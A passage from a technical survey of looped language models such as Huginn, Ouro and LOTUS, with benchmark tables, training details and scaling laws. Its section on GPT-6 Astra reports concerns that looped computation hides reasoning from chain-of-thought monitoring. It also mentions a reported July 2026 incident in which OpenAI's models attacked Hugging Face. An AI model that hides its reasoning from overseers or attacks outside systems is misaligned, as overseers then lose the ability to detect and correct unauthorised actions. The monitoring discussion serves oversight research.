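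Geiping and colleagues also tried giving the block its step number, as the Universal Transformer does. They found that this "interacts badly with path independence" and produced models that could not extrapolate. This supports the worry that a step number lets a block learn different behaviour for different steps. However, the experiments were preliminary and they give no figures for them, and Chen's small graph network worked well with step markers it had never been trained on.

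The first two attempts to train the full-size model failed. In the first, each loop made the states of different tokens more alike, until the model predicted the same state for every token. In the second, the model predicted equally well with one loop or 32, because it had learned early in training to ignore the incoming state. For the third attempt, which succeeded, Geiping and colleagues changed where the layers rescale their values and lowered the peak learning rate to a tenth of the first run's. The second attempt already had a recurrent block, a state fed back into it and an adjustable loop count, so these features do not ensure that extra loops improve predictions.

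### Accuracy from one loop to 32

The table gives the finished model's accuracy in percent. SciQ and the two ARC tests (unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles) contain science questions, HellaSwag requires choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, and MMLU covers many school and university subjects. Guessing gives 25% on these five tests. WinoGrande requires working out what an ambiguous word refers to, and guessing gives 50%.

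| Benchmark | 1 loop | 4 loops | 8 loops | 16 loops | 32 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 47.1 | 80.0 | 92.1 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 34.9 | 49.1 | 65.1 | 69.5 | 69.9 |
| HellaSwag | 29.3 | 43.5 | 58.5 | 64.7 | 65.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 24.1 | 28.0 | 35.2 | 37.7 | 38.2 |
| MMLU | 23.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 | 31.3 | 31.4 |
| WinoGrande | 49.4 | 55.2 | 55.6 | 57.8 | 59.4 |

These figures come from the conference version of the paper. The first version has the same results for 32 loops but different ones for four, eight and 16. For example, its HellaSwag score after 16 loops is 48.7%.

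Accuracy on SciQ, which mostly tests recall of facts, is almost at its maximum after eight loops. On MMLU it is still near chance at that point, and nearly all of the gain comes between eight and 16 loops. Going from 16 to 32 loops adds less than one point on every test in the table except WinoGrande. Geiping and colleagues describe the curves as always sigmoidal, meaning that accuracy starts flat, rises steeply and levels off, with the rise coming later on harder tasks.

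The largest gain is on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. When the model first sees eight worked examples and writes out its reasoning, it solves none of the problems with one loop and 34.8% or 42.1% with 32 loops, depending on how strictly the scoring program reads the answers. The model combines looping with written reasoning here, since the block runs 32 times for every token of the written solution.

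The number of useful loops also depends on how much context the prompt contains. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained only the question, after about 20 when it also included one solved example, and after 32 when it included 25 to 50. Geiping and colleagues infer that the model uses the extra loops to extract information from the examples.

They draw a similar conclusion from OpenBookQA, a science test that can include a relevant fact with each question. Including the fact raised Huginn's score from 38.2% to 49.2%, and that of OLMo-2, a conventional model with 7 billion parameters, from 46.2% to 53.4%. They interpret this to mean that Huginn has memorised fewer facts but can reason well about those it receives. However, Pythia-12B, an older model without loops, gained 12.6 points, so the comparison gives little support for a special benefit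 from looping.

### Running past 32 loops

Geiping and colleagues averaged the weights from 75 late checkpoints to get a slightly better model, which scored 47.2% on GSM8K with 64 loops. Its reported scores with 32 or fewer loops are 44.8% and 46%, so the extra loops helped little.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Late Entry in Looped Language Models*, fine-tuned Huginn on instructions and on a faster way of generating text. They then tested this fine-tuned model, not the released one, on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, using the same weights at four loop counts.

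| Loops | Effective depth | GSM8K accuracy | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 36 layers | 26.7% | 78.6 |
| 16 | 68 layers | 38.2% | 42.1 |
| 32 | 132 layers | 39.1% | 21.9 |
| 64 | 260 layers | 39.7% | 11.1 |

Going from 32 to 64 loops halves the speed and raises the score by 0.6 points, or about eight problems, which could be chance. *Looped Latent Attention* (2026) offers a likely reason for the plateau. Over 32 loops, the keys and values that Huginn's attention computes from the hidden state move towards a fixed point, and each loop changes them less than the one before.

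*Agreement rather than normalisation keeps depth reusable in looped language models* (2026) reports the longest runs, which tested the released model on three families of tasks without any examples. On "circuit", accuracy was 31.1% at eight loops, 44.8% at 32 and 45.1% at 256. On "hops", it stayed near zero at every loop count. On "paragg", it peaked at 17.1% with eight loops and then stayed at or below 6%. Huginn did not reach the study's minimum level of competence on any of the three, so the study draws no conclusion from these figures. They show no sign of the collapse seen in the early maze solvers. On "circuit", the model kept its accuracy up to 256 loops, eight times the average training depth, but gained almost nothing beyond 32.

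Jin and colleagues also found that a token needs fewer loops if earlier tokens have had many. In one test, the model ran only eight loops on each new token before producing an output, but it attended to the entries that earlier tokens had stored in the last eight of their 32 loops. It then completed all 32 loops for that token before moving on to the next. Accuracy on GSM8K was 39.6%, the same as when the model ran all 32 loops before each output. Accuracy was 26.3% when the model stopped after eight loops on every token and never ran the rest. In this fine-tuned model, much of the benefit of running more loops therefore comes through the stored states of earlier tokens.

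### The computation of a 50-billion-parameter model

In the abstract of the first version, Geiping and colleagues claim that Huginn can improve "up to a computation load equivalent to 50 billion parameters". In an ordinary transformer, the computation for each token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, because each weight is used once. Huginn uses the 1.5 billion parameters of its recurrent block 32 times, which takes as much computation as using 48 billion parameters once. The other two billion parameters bring the total to about 50 billion. Geiping and colleagues estimate that the computation for training is closer to that of a 32-billion-parameter model, because most loops skip the compute-intensive backward pass. They dropped the claim from the abstract of the conference version but kept a form of it in the main text.

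The claim concerns the amount of computation and does not mean that Huginn performs as well as a model with 50 billion parameters. The paper compares Huginn with OLMo-2-32B, a conventional model with 32 billion parameters, at a checkpoint where OLMo had also been trained on 800 billion tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent, with Huginn running 32 loops. MATH contains competition problems, and HumanEval tests programming.

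| Benchmark | Huginn | OLMo-2-32B at 800 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 38.2 | 54.7 |
| HellaSwag | 65.2 | 79.9 |
| MMLU | 31.4 | 59.5 |
| GSM8K | 28.1 | 28.4 |
| MATH | 12.6 | 5.7 |
| HumanEval | 23.2 | 17.7 |

(This GSM8K test does not use the written reasoning described above.) Huginn is far behind on knowledge and everyday plausibility, level on school mathematics, and ahead on harder mathematics and code. This could be because loops help with reasoning, while storing facts takes parameters. It could also be because Geiping and colleagues chose training data rich in code and mathematics, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

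Geiping and colleagues removed the difference in data by training their own baseline on 180 billion tokens and comparing it with Huginn at the same point in training. The baseline has the same eight layers and the same number of parameters as Huginn, but it passes through the middle block only once, both in training and in use.

| Benchmark | Baseline | Huginn, 1 loop | Huginn, 32 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
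| SciQ | 73.2 | 54.1 | 80.6 |
| HellaSwag | 37.3 | 29.2 | 48.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 27.0 | 23.7 | 29.2 |
| GSM8K, written reasoning | 2.2 | 0.2 | 10.2 |

With equal parameters and data, the looped model does better on every test here and scores about five times as high on GSM8K. But its 32 loops take roughly 16 times as much computation per token as one pass. Geiping and colleagues leave a comparison with a conventional model trained with the same amount of computation to future work.

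As Huginn's training went from 180 billion to 800 billion tokens, its GSM8K score with 32 loops rose from 10.2% to 42.1%, while its scores with one loop hardly changed or, on SciQ, fell. Geiping and colleagues conclude that the later improvements lie entirely in the iterations of the recurrent block. ARC Prize found the opposite for HRM, whose results with a single segment improved greatly when it was trained with many. The difference may come from the training methods. HRM had to produce an answer after every segment, whereas Huginn almost never trained with a single loop, so its coda got little practice decoding the state after one loop.

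### Stopping when the prediction settles

Huginn can also choose the number of loops for each token without any training for this purpose. After every loop, the program computes the probabilities of the next token and compares them with those from the loop before, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(p, q) = Σ p log(p/q),

where p and q are the two sets of probabilities and the sum covers all possible tokens. The loop stops when D falls below 0.0005. With only two possible tokens, a change from 90% and 10% to 91% and 9% gives about 0.0006, so the loop continues. A change to 90.5% and 9.5% gives about 0.0001, and the loop stops.

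If one token stops looping early, a later token that runs more loops may need a stored entry that the earlier token never produced. The program then uses the earlier token's deepest available entry. This works without retraining because the same weights produce the entries at every loop. For the same reason, Huginn can store only a few entries per token and overwrite the oldest, which avoids most of the extra memory that looping usually requires.

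On a conversation test scored out of ten, the stopping rule lowered the average from 5.63 to 5.56. Questions about moral scenarios took 3.5 more loops on average than high-school mathematics. Yet Huginn has trouble with mathematics, so a prediction that settles quickly is not necessarily easy or correct. Because the rule compares predictions, it can also stop a run whose hidden state keeps changing, like the hidden states of the maze solvers that alternated between two states.

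### Adding loops to a trained model

Training Huginn took 4,096 graphics processors about ten days. In *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the computation needed by converting existing models with about a billion parameters into recurrent ones. Layers in a transformer add their output to a shared running total, so a later layer can often use its own output as input.

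McLeish and colleagues kept the first four of TinyLlama's 22 layers as the prelude, the last four as the coda and the eight before the coda as the recurrent block. They discarded the remaining six. They then trained the result with random loop counts, as in Huginn, and raised the average count gradually to save computation. In a test with layers from Llama-3.2-1B, a copy that started from random weights still performed much worse after 120 billion tokens than one that started from trained weights. They estimate that it would have needed at least 950 billion tokens to catch up.

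Removing layers damages a model's general language ability, so the researchers first trained the converted model on ordinary web text to restore that ability, then on a mixture rich in mathematics. The table compares a converted TinyLlama, trained with an average of four loops, with the original model after the same two phases of training.

| Benchmark | Converted, 1 loop | Converted, 32 loops | Original |
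|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 26.5% | 51.2% | 45.2% |
| MATH | 9.7% | 14.2% | 12.8% |
| MMLU | 36.2% | 44.8% | 44.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 31.6% | 37.7% | 36.5% |

The converted model has fewer parameters than the original and does clearly better on GSM8K. Its advantage on MATH is doubtful, because the original scored 14.4% without the repair phase. At 32 loops, the converted model also runs 264 layers for each token, compared with 22 for the original. However, McLeish and colleagues report that converted models reached higher accuracy on mathematics than the originals for the same amount of training computation in all three model families they tried.

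This model ran for eight times its average training depth without losing accuracy overall, but the table covers only two loop counts, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came after the fourth loop. The model scored higher than Huginn on MMLU and GSM8K with about a fifth as many parameters, excluding input and output embeddings. TinyLlama had already been trained on three trillion tokens, so the quality of the weights inside the loop can matter more than the number of loops.

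### More computation on the same test, or harder problems

The experiments support the claim that Huginn answers more questions on a fixed test when it runs more loops. They do not test whether it extrapolates to harder problems, because nobody knows how many steps a GSM8K problem requires of the model, or how hard the hardest problem in its 800 billion training tokens was. Researchers could test extrapolation on bit-string tasks because they could train on 32 bits and test on 512.

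The shape of the curves also gives no reason to infer the second claim from the first. Nearly all of the improvement comes as the loop count rises towards its training average from very low counts, on which the model had little training. Accuracy then levels off, even on tests such as GSM8K, where more than half of the problems remain unsolved. If longer runs let the model solve harder problems, accuracy should keep rising on these tests. Accuracy does take more loops to level off on harder tests, but the adaptive networks that Graves trained also took more steps on harder inputs, even though none of those inputs were harder than their training data. McLeish and colleagues list as an unsolved problem how to build models that solve harder problems by looping for longer.

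Shapiro (2026), in *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, tested the second claim directly on a smaller scale. He converted the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-0.5B into a looped model and trained it on a task with a known number of steps, so that each loop carried out one step. He supervised the intermediate steps at first, and later only the final answer. The model then solved problems about 1.5 times as deep as those in training, with at least 70% accuracy up to 18 steps.

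The loop also kept stepping after it had reached the answer, so a user has to know how many steps a problem needs. Shapiro trained one version by adjusting 6 million added parameters and another by adjusting all 180 million in the block. Their overall accuracy was 83.8% and 84.0%, but the first did better on problems of up to 11 steps and worse on longer ones.

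## Language models that loop only a few times: Ouro, converted models and the reports on GPT-6 Astra

Huginn was trained with about 32 loops on average, but several later language models loop only two to eight times. Their main appeal is better performance for a given number of parameters, and few of their designers test whether running more loops lets them solve harder problems.

### Four passes through the whole stack

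Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced Ouro in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*. They trained it on 7.7 trillion tokens, almost ten times as many as Huginn. The smaller version has 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers, and the larger has 2.6 billion in 48. Both run the entire stack four times, for effective depths of 96 and 192 layers. The text enters only at the start, so there is no input injection.

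Zhu and colleagues first trained a 24-layer model with eight loops for 3 trillion tokens, but its error repeatedly jumped. They suspect that small disturbances grew as the training signal passed back through the loops. They cut the number of loops to four for the remaining 4.7 trillion tokens. At the same point, they made the larger model by duplicating the 24 layers. Running its 48 layers four times gives the same effective depth as running 24 layers eight times.

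### Learning when to leave the loop

After every loop, Ouro's head predicts the next token and a small exit gate gives a probability of stopping. The overall probability p(t) of stopping at loop t follows the same formula as in PonderNet, except that the last loop takes whatever probability remains. The halting values 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 from the earlier example would give the four loops probabilities of 0.10, 0.27, 0.25 and 0.38. Training minimises

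Σ p(t) ℓ(t) − β H(p), where H(p) = −Σ p(t) log p(t).

Here ℓ(t) is the prediction error after loop t, and the entropy H(p) is largest when all loops are equally likely. Without the entropy term, the gate would end up always choosing the last loop, because later loops usually predict slightly better. As the gate shifts probability towards them, they receive more of the training signal and improve further, so the gate shifts still more probability to them.

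For fixed errors, the best probabilities are proportional to exp(−ℓ(t)/β). β was 0.05 for most of training, so a loop whose error is 0.05 lower than another's gets 2.7 times the probability.

In a second stage, Zhu and colleagues freeze the language model and train only the gate. For each token they measure how much the latest loop reduced the error. If the reduction is I, the gate's target probability of continuing is

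1 / (1 + exp(−50(I − 0.005))).

A reduction of 0.1 gives a target of 0.99. The paper describes targets near 0 as the signal to stop, but the reduction I is never negative, so the target can't go below 0.44. Even when a loop brings no improvement, the gate learns to stop with a probability of only about 56%.

The model stops looping once the accumulated probability of stopping passes a threshold the user sets. With this trained gate, it reached about 66% accuracy on MMLU using an average of 2.5 loops, compared with 67.35% when every token got four. A simpler rule, which stops the loop when the hidden state changes little from one loop to the next, came within one or two points of the trained gate at moderate loop counts.

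### Ouro against models with more parameters

Zhu and colleagues compare Ouro with conventional models that have two to three times as many parameters. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of Ouro and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on some of the tests. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, BBH is a collection of reasoning puzzles, and MATH500 contains competition problems.

| Benchmark | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3-4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3-8B |
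|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.4 | 73.2 | 74.6 | 76.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 48.6 | 51.4 | 55.7 | 53.7 |
| BBH | 71.0 | 71.0 | 80.5 | 77.7 |
| HellaSwag | 74.3 | 75.7 | 79.7 | 79.6 |
| GSM8K | 78.9 | 72.9 | 81.6 | 83.1 |
| MATH500 | 82.4 | 59.6 | 90.9 | 62.3 |
| HumanEval | 74.4 | 77.4 | 78.7 | 84.8 |

Ouro roughly matches models two to three times its size, even though one of them, Qwen3, trained on 36 trillion tokens. But it doesn't save computation, because running 1.4 billion parameters four times takes more computation per token than running 4 billion once. The same is true of the larger Ouro model and its counterpart.

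The comparison also can't isolate the effect of looping, because the training data differ. Ouro's last training stage included many questions with worked solutions, which may explain part of its very large lead on MATH500. The lead shrinks or reverses on some harder tests. Further training on 8.3 million examples, mostly of mathematics and code, turned the larger Ouro into a "Thinking" version that writes out its reasoning. This version scored 50.3% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students, against 66.7% for Qwen3-8B. On OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, it scored 76.4% against Qwen3-8B's 75.3%.

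While generating text, Ouro can avoid most of the extra memory that looping usually requires. When Zhu and colleagues kept only the cached entries from the fourth loop, the smaller model's GSM8K score went from 78.92% to 78.85%. With only the first loop's entries, it fell to 18.73%. The model still needs the entries from all four loops while it reads the prompt.

### Storing facts and combining them

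To find out what the loops contribute, Zhu and colleagues trained small models on artificial tasks in which they controlled every fact. The first task tested only memorisation. They generated biographies of 20,000 to 500,000 invented people, each with a birth date, university, employer and two other attributes, and measured how many bits of this information the models could reproduce. Models with 1 to 40 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter, whether they ran their layers once or four times.

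The second task was arithmetic modulo 23, in which only the remainder after division by 23 counts. For example, (5 × 7) + 4 is 39, which leaves a remainder of 16. The facts are few and easy to store, but the model has to combine them in the right order and give the result without writing any steps. The table shows accuracy on expressions with 10, 16 and 24 operations. Each length had its own model, trained on expressions up to that length.

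| Layers × loops | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 1 | 21.5% | 8.4% | 7.5% |
| 2 × 6 | 98.1% | 96.3% | 78.0% |
| 3 × 1 | 75.4% | 29.8% | 11.0% |
| 3 × 4 | 97.9% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
| 6 × 1 | 84.7% | 59.5% | 20.0% |
| 6 × 2 | 93.4% | 88.5% | 35.1% |
| 12 × 1 | 93.6% | 94.4% | 34.8% |

Every looped model beat the one-pass model with the same number of parameters. More surprisingly, three layers looped four times scored 92.2% on the longest expressions, while twelve separate layers using the same amount of computation scored 34.8%. Training didn't find the weights that would have let the separate layers match the loop, as was also the case for the feed-forward networks on bit strings.

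A third task used three-link versions of questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of A?" Models with more loops needed fewer distinct training questions to answer new ones. Zhu and colleagues suggest that sharing weights shrinks the set of functions to search during training.

These experiments give good evidence that loops help a model combine facts but not store them. They don't test extrapolation, because no test expression was longer than the longest in training, and each model ran for the number of loops it was trained with.

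### Past the fourth loop

Zhu and colleagues also ran the finished Ouro models for one to eight loops. The table gives accuracy in percent on MMLU for the base models and on OlympiadBench for the Thinking versions.

| Loops | MMLU, 1.4B | MMLU, 2.6B | OlympiadBench, 1.4B | OlympiadBench, 2.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2 | 51.6 | 2.2 | 19.0 |
| 2 | 60.4 | 67.6 | 59.7 | 68.6 |
| 3 | 66.7 | 73.6 | 70.7 | 75.6 |
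| 4 | 67.5 | 74.6 | 71.6 | 76.4 |
| 5 | 66.6 | 74.4 | 72.3 | 71.9 |
| 6 | 65.8 | 73.8 | 69.5 | 69.2 |
| 8 | 64.5 | 72.2 | 66.8 | 39.3 |

On MMLU, accuracy declines slowly after the fourth loop. On OlympiadBench, the larger model loses almost half its score by the eighth loop, which is more severe overthinking than Huginn has shown. A possible reason is that the Thinking model writes long solutions, so a slightly worse prediction at each token is more likely to cause an error somewhere in the argument. That wouldn't explain why the smaller model's score falls so much less.

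Zhu and colleagues count loops five to eight as extrapolation, but the smaller model was trained with eight loops for its first 3 trillion tokens. During later training with four loops, it evidently lost whatever it had learned about using the other four.

On 330 requests for prohibited content, however, the base models' answers kept becoming less harmful as the loop count rose, even beyond four. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the extra loops help the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones. But a model that is losing accuracy may also write harmful answers that are less useful, so this result is hard to interpret.

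### A fourth loop for a model trained with three

Converting an existing model takes less compute than training one like Ouro from the start. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *UpLoop*, converted Qwen3-4B with about 13 billion tokens of fine-tuning. They repeat each layer before moving on to the next, rather than repeating a whole block of layers. For three layers A, B and C, a looped block runs ABC, ABC, ABC, while UpLoop runs AAA, BBB, CCC. A trained model's early layers are adapted to input that resembles raw text, and its late layers produce something close to a prediction, so looping a block gives the early layers unfamiliar input. Repeating each layer in place avoids this. The first and last three layers run only once.

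The first pass through a layer works as in the original model. On later passes, learned gates scale down what the layer writes into the state. The gates are separate for each layer, each pass and each number in the state, so the passes share most of their weights but aren't identical. The training loss includes the error after every pass and a penalty

max(0, ℓ(r + 1) − ℓ(r) + 0.05)

that applies unless each pass lowers the error by at least 0.05. If the error falls from 1.00 to 0.97, the penalty is 0.02.

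The average score on 20 benchmarks was 51.90% without loops, 55.56% with two loops and 58.07% with three. Repeating the layers three times without gates gave 54.60%. Chen and colleagues report that earlier looped models stopped improving after two loops, and they present the gain from a third as overcoming that limit. However, Ouro had already gained about six points on MMLU from its third loop.

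They then ran the three-loop model for a fourth loop without further training, reusing the gates from the third. The table compares this model with one trained for four loops.

| Benchmark | Trained and run with 3 | Trained with 3, run with 4 | Trained and run with 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 36.61 | 34.66 | 39.53 |
| AIME 2026 | 36.09 | 33.99 | 39.27 |
| OlympiadBench | 60.81 | 59.52 | 59.00 |
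| HumanEval+ (code) | 68.29 | 71.95 | 73.78 |
| MBPP+ (code) | 60.32 | 64.81 | 64.29 |
| Aider (code) | 43.61 | 43.86 | 37.59 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.03 | 71.00 | 69.33 |
| MMLU-Pro | 57.54 | 57.61 | 59.56 |
| Average of all 20 | 58.07 | 58.55 | 58.70 |

The average rose by half a point, but scores improved on all six coding tests and fell on all five mathematics tests. The individual drops are small. AIME has 30 problems a year, so two points amount to less than one problem, though the scores average 64 attempts at each problem. But the drops are consistent across the mathematics tests, and on both AIME papers the model trained with four loops gained about three points. A fourth loop can evidently help with these problems when the weights have been trained for it, but the untrained fourth loop didn't, even though more steps of reasoning should matter most on such problems.

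### One set of weights for two, four or eight loops

Ciccone, Taati and Jeddi (2026) designed *LoopFormer* to work well with fewer loops than its maximum. They treat a run as an interval from time 0 to time 1 and give the block the current time and the next step size at every loop. Eight loops take steps of 1/8, and four loops take steps of 1/4. In training, each batch of text goes through the full eight loops and also through a shorter run with a random schedule of steps. An extra loss term pulls the final state of the short run towards that of the long one.

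The table compares three layers looped up to eight times with unlooped models that execute the same number of layers. Each cell gives perplexity on a large text collection (lower is better), then average accuracy on ten language tests. All the looped results come from the same weights, while the three unlooped models are separate networks.

| Layers executed | Separate layers | LoopFormer |
|---|---|---|
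| 24 | 9.49, 45.3% | 10.28, 44.8% |
| 12 | 9.98, 44.9% | 11.12, 43.7% |
| 6 | 11.13, 42.7% | 14.30, 40.4% |

At full depth, the looped model stays close on the language tests with an eighth of the layers, but it predicts text less well. With two loops, a simpler looped model with early exits did better, reaching a perplexity of 12.61 and a score of 41.0% on the language tests. With four loops, the best and worst step schedules differed by about 1.4 in perplexity, and the best ones took large steps early and small steps late.

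Geiping and colleagues found that giving Huginn a step number kept it from extrapolating. LoopFormer gives its block even more information about the step, and this works because the model never has to run outside the range used in training. A user could request sixteen steps of 1/16, but Ciccone and colleagues define the method only up to the maximum number of steps used in training.

### Scaling laws for training longer and running longer

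How much a model gains from extra loops in training, and how much from extra loops afterwards, are separate quantities. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, measured both. Their model has Huginn's general layout, and they write its update as

s(t+1) = A s(t) + B e + R(s(t), e),

where e is the output of the opening layers and R stands for everything nonlinear in the block. If A can stretch the state, the state may grow with every loop. In earlier designs, A either leaves the state's size unchanged or has no constraint, and the training runs that failed had learned an A whose largest eigenvalue reached 1 or more. Parcae multiplies each number in the state by its own factor, exp(−Δ exp(a)), where Δ is a positive step size and a is a learned number. The factor is always below 1. With Δ = 0.5 and a = 0, for instance, it is 0.61.

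This constraint applies only to the linear part. Unlike the contraction in Bear and colleagues' networks, it doesn't guarantee a single fixed point, but it made training much more reliable. In one test, Parcae trained successfully at all five learning rates, while a looped model without the constraint did so only at the lowest.

A 1.3-billion-parameter Parcae with eight loops scored 28.4 on Core, a combined score over many language tests. An unlooped transformer with the same number of parameters and the same data scored 25.5. A 770-million-parameter Parcae scored 25.1, almost as high as the larger transformer.

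To find the scaling law for training, Prairie and colleagues fixed the number of parameters and the total computation, then varied the number of loops per token, so that more loops left fewer tokens to train on. The best average loop count grew roughly as the computation to the power 0.40, and the best number of tokens as the computation to the power 0.78. With ten times the computation, it is therefore best to use about 2.5 times as many loops and six times as much text. For the model with 140 million parameters, the best count rose from two loops at the smallest budget to ten at a budget 64 times larger. At the two smallest budgets, the unlooped version still had a better Core score than the looped one.

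These experiments hold the parameter count fixed, so they don't show whether a developer who can enlarge the model should loop it instead. The law also comes from models with 140 and 370 million parameters.

For loops added after training, the error follows a different curve:

error after T loops = floor + Z exp(−zT/μ).

Here μ is the average loop count in training, Z and z are fitted constants, and the floor is approximately the error that the training law predicts for μ loops. If 2% of Z remains at T = μ, doubling the loops squares that fraction to 0.04%, so almost nothing is left to gain. At all four model sizes, the improvement levelled off near T = μ. Running a trained model for more loops can bring its error closer to the floor but not below it. Training with more loops lowers the floor, but a model trained with twelve loops needs twice as many at run time as one trained with six to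 come equally close to its floor.

### Why a few loops amount to added depth

Unrolled, the smaller Ouro is a 96-layer network whose weights repeat every 24 layers. Extra depth usually helps a language model, whether the layers are new or repeated. Saunshi and colleagues trained four-layer models with between one and twelve loops and found that accuracy followed

α log D + β,

where D is the effective depth and α and β are fitted constants. Going from 4 to 8 layers thus adds as much accuracy as going from 24 to 48. On basic reasoning tasks, α was 1.19 times as large for loops as for separate layers. But each loop count in that series had its own trained model. The formula describes the benefit of training a deeper network, and it can't predict what happens when a finished one runs longer.

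Ouro's large gains from one loop to four all fall within the number of loops it was trained with. UpLoop also gains from a fourth loop, which is more than it was trained with. But it was tested on the same benchmarks as before, and, as with Huginn's benchmarks, the number of steps their problems require is unknown. The gain therefore can't show that running the model for more loops solves harder problems.

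The number of loops needed also depends less on a problem's difficulty than in the hand-worked graph. Each loop of Ouro contains 24 or 48 layers with attention over the whole text, so a single loop may follow several links. A problem with ten links might then need no more loops than one with five.

Training with a few loops also leaves passes beyond those used in training unconstrained, as in the early deep-thinking networks. If training always uses four passes, the block can learn to prepare the state on the first and convert it for the output head on the fourth, because the state can encode how many passes have run. Ouro and UpLoop have no equivalent of the progressive loss that Bansal and colleagues used against this problem.

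### Six loops in place of a written solution

Loops can also replace reasoning that a model would otherwise write out. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) tested this in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* by applying a method called LOTUS to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a conventional language model.

They insert 150 blank positions between the question and the answer, in six blocks of 25, one for each step of the solution. The whole model runs over these positions six times, updating all of them together, and receives the original blank vectors again at each loop. After the last loop, each position is trained to predict one token of the written solution. If the solution is "3 × 4 = 12" and then "12 + 5 = 17", the first block has to encode the first step and the second block the next. At test time the model generates only the answer, using the hidden states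 in the blocks, without writing out the steps.

On the GSM8K word problems, LOTUS scored 70.0%, compared with 71.5% for the same model trained to write its steps and 38.3% for one trained to answer immediately. On three other arithmetic tests, it averaged 63.9%, compared with 62.1% for written reasoning. Its reasoning phase took 133 milliseconds, compared with 339 for written reasoning. When the training solutions were full sentences instead of short formulas, the two methods scored 68.1% and 68.4%, and LOTUS's reasoning phase was 6.9 times as fast.

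The written solutions in this comparison are short, and 99% of GSM8K solutions fit in six blocks. The test therefore doesn't show whether hidden reasoning could replace the long chains that current reasoning models write.

The next table compares models trained for each loop count with the six-loop model run for the same number.

| Loops run | Trained with that number | Trained with six |
|---|---|---|
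| 2 | 14.6% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 23.2% | 55.0% |
| 4 | 52.6% | 63.5% |
| 5 | 68.1% | 68.7% |
| 6 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 7 | not tested | 69.3% |

A seventh loop brought no gain, but training with six loops produced weights that worked far better even when run for only two or three. ARC Prize saw the same pattern in HRM. In both cases, much of the benefit comes from the weights that looped training finds.

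### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

Hidden reasoning is faster than written reasoning, but people can't read it directly. This tradeoff became a public dispute at the start of September 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* linked recurrent depth to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was about to release. The article reported that a new technique had improved Astra's performance but that Astra and models like it would reveal less of their thinking.

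In the Fortune article *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, Kahn (2026) wrote that OpenAI uses looping in part of the model's architecture. OpenAI's researchers objected more to the alarm than to the claim that the model uses looping. According to Kahn, they said they had limited looping so that the model's reasoning stays legible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the company cares deeply about monitoring the chain of thought and would share more about the architecture later. He expects such monitoring to get harder, but for reasons "not contingent on architecture changes".

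Astra's number of loops, which of its layers repeat and whether the loop count can vary are all unconfirmed. Also unconfirmed is a statement attributed to Pachocki that the depth of Astra's computation graph is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. GPT-4's depth isn't public, so the statement would give only a ratio, not a layer count. It would fit a stack as deep as GPT-4's that runs every layer twice or loops a third of its layers four times. Either would be a modest increase compared with Ouro, which quadruples the depth of its stack.

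Kahn also reports that looping lets a model use less computation per prompt. A loop by itself adds computation, but the claim could still be true if a looped model reaches the same quality with fewer parameters, or writes fewer tokens because it does more computation between them, as LOTUS does. OpenAI hasn't confirmed which of these, if either, applies to Astra.

Critics worry about oversight, because companies read their models' written reasoning to catch unauthorised actions. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank in Washington, told Kahn that this reasoning was one of the few ways investigators could reconstruct how OpenAI's models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July 2026. He called the use of recurrent depth "potentially reckless". Before Pachocki replied, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed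 to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Other experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent. If looping becomes normal, competitors may extend it until a model's reasoning is entirely hidden.

How much reasoning a looped model can do without writing it down depends on how much computation the loops add. Every transformer already performs many unwritten steps before producing each token, and doubling its depth at most doubles that number. A model that must write intermediate results to finish a long task would still have to write them with twice the depth, but less often. With many more loops, it might not need to.

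Hidden steps can sometimes be read. When Fan and colleagues passed LOTUS's final states through the model's output head, the correct token of the written solution was the first choice 70.9% of the time. However, LOTUS was trained specifically for that, and it is unknown whether OpenAI trained Astra's loops in a comparable way. Astra's loop count is also unconfirmed, so we can't tell from its benchmark scores how much looping contributed to them, or whether a longer run would solve harder problems.

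## What the hidden states of looped language models do

Most looped language models, including Huginn and Ouro, learn only to predict the next token. Unlike LOTUS, they get no training that makes their hidden steps readable, so researchers have to infer what the loops do from the hidden states.

### Measuring a trajectory

A looped language model has a separate trajectory of hidden states for every token, and each hidden state is a long list of numbers. Researchers use four main measures to interpret them, and each can be misleading.

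- Step size is the length of s(t+1) − s(t). Shrinking steps don't prove that a state is settling. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit.
- The angle between successive steps indicates whether the state keeps moving in the same direction. Its cosine is 1 for a straight path and 0.5 for a circle completed in six equal steps. It doesn't depend on how far the state moves.
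- Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the states vary most, and researchers plot the trajectory along the first few. Such a plot hides all other movement, so a corkscrew path seen end-on looks like a circle.
- Decoding uses the model's own output layers to turn an intermediate state into a prediction. It misses information in a form that those layers cannot read.

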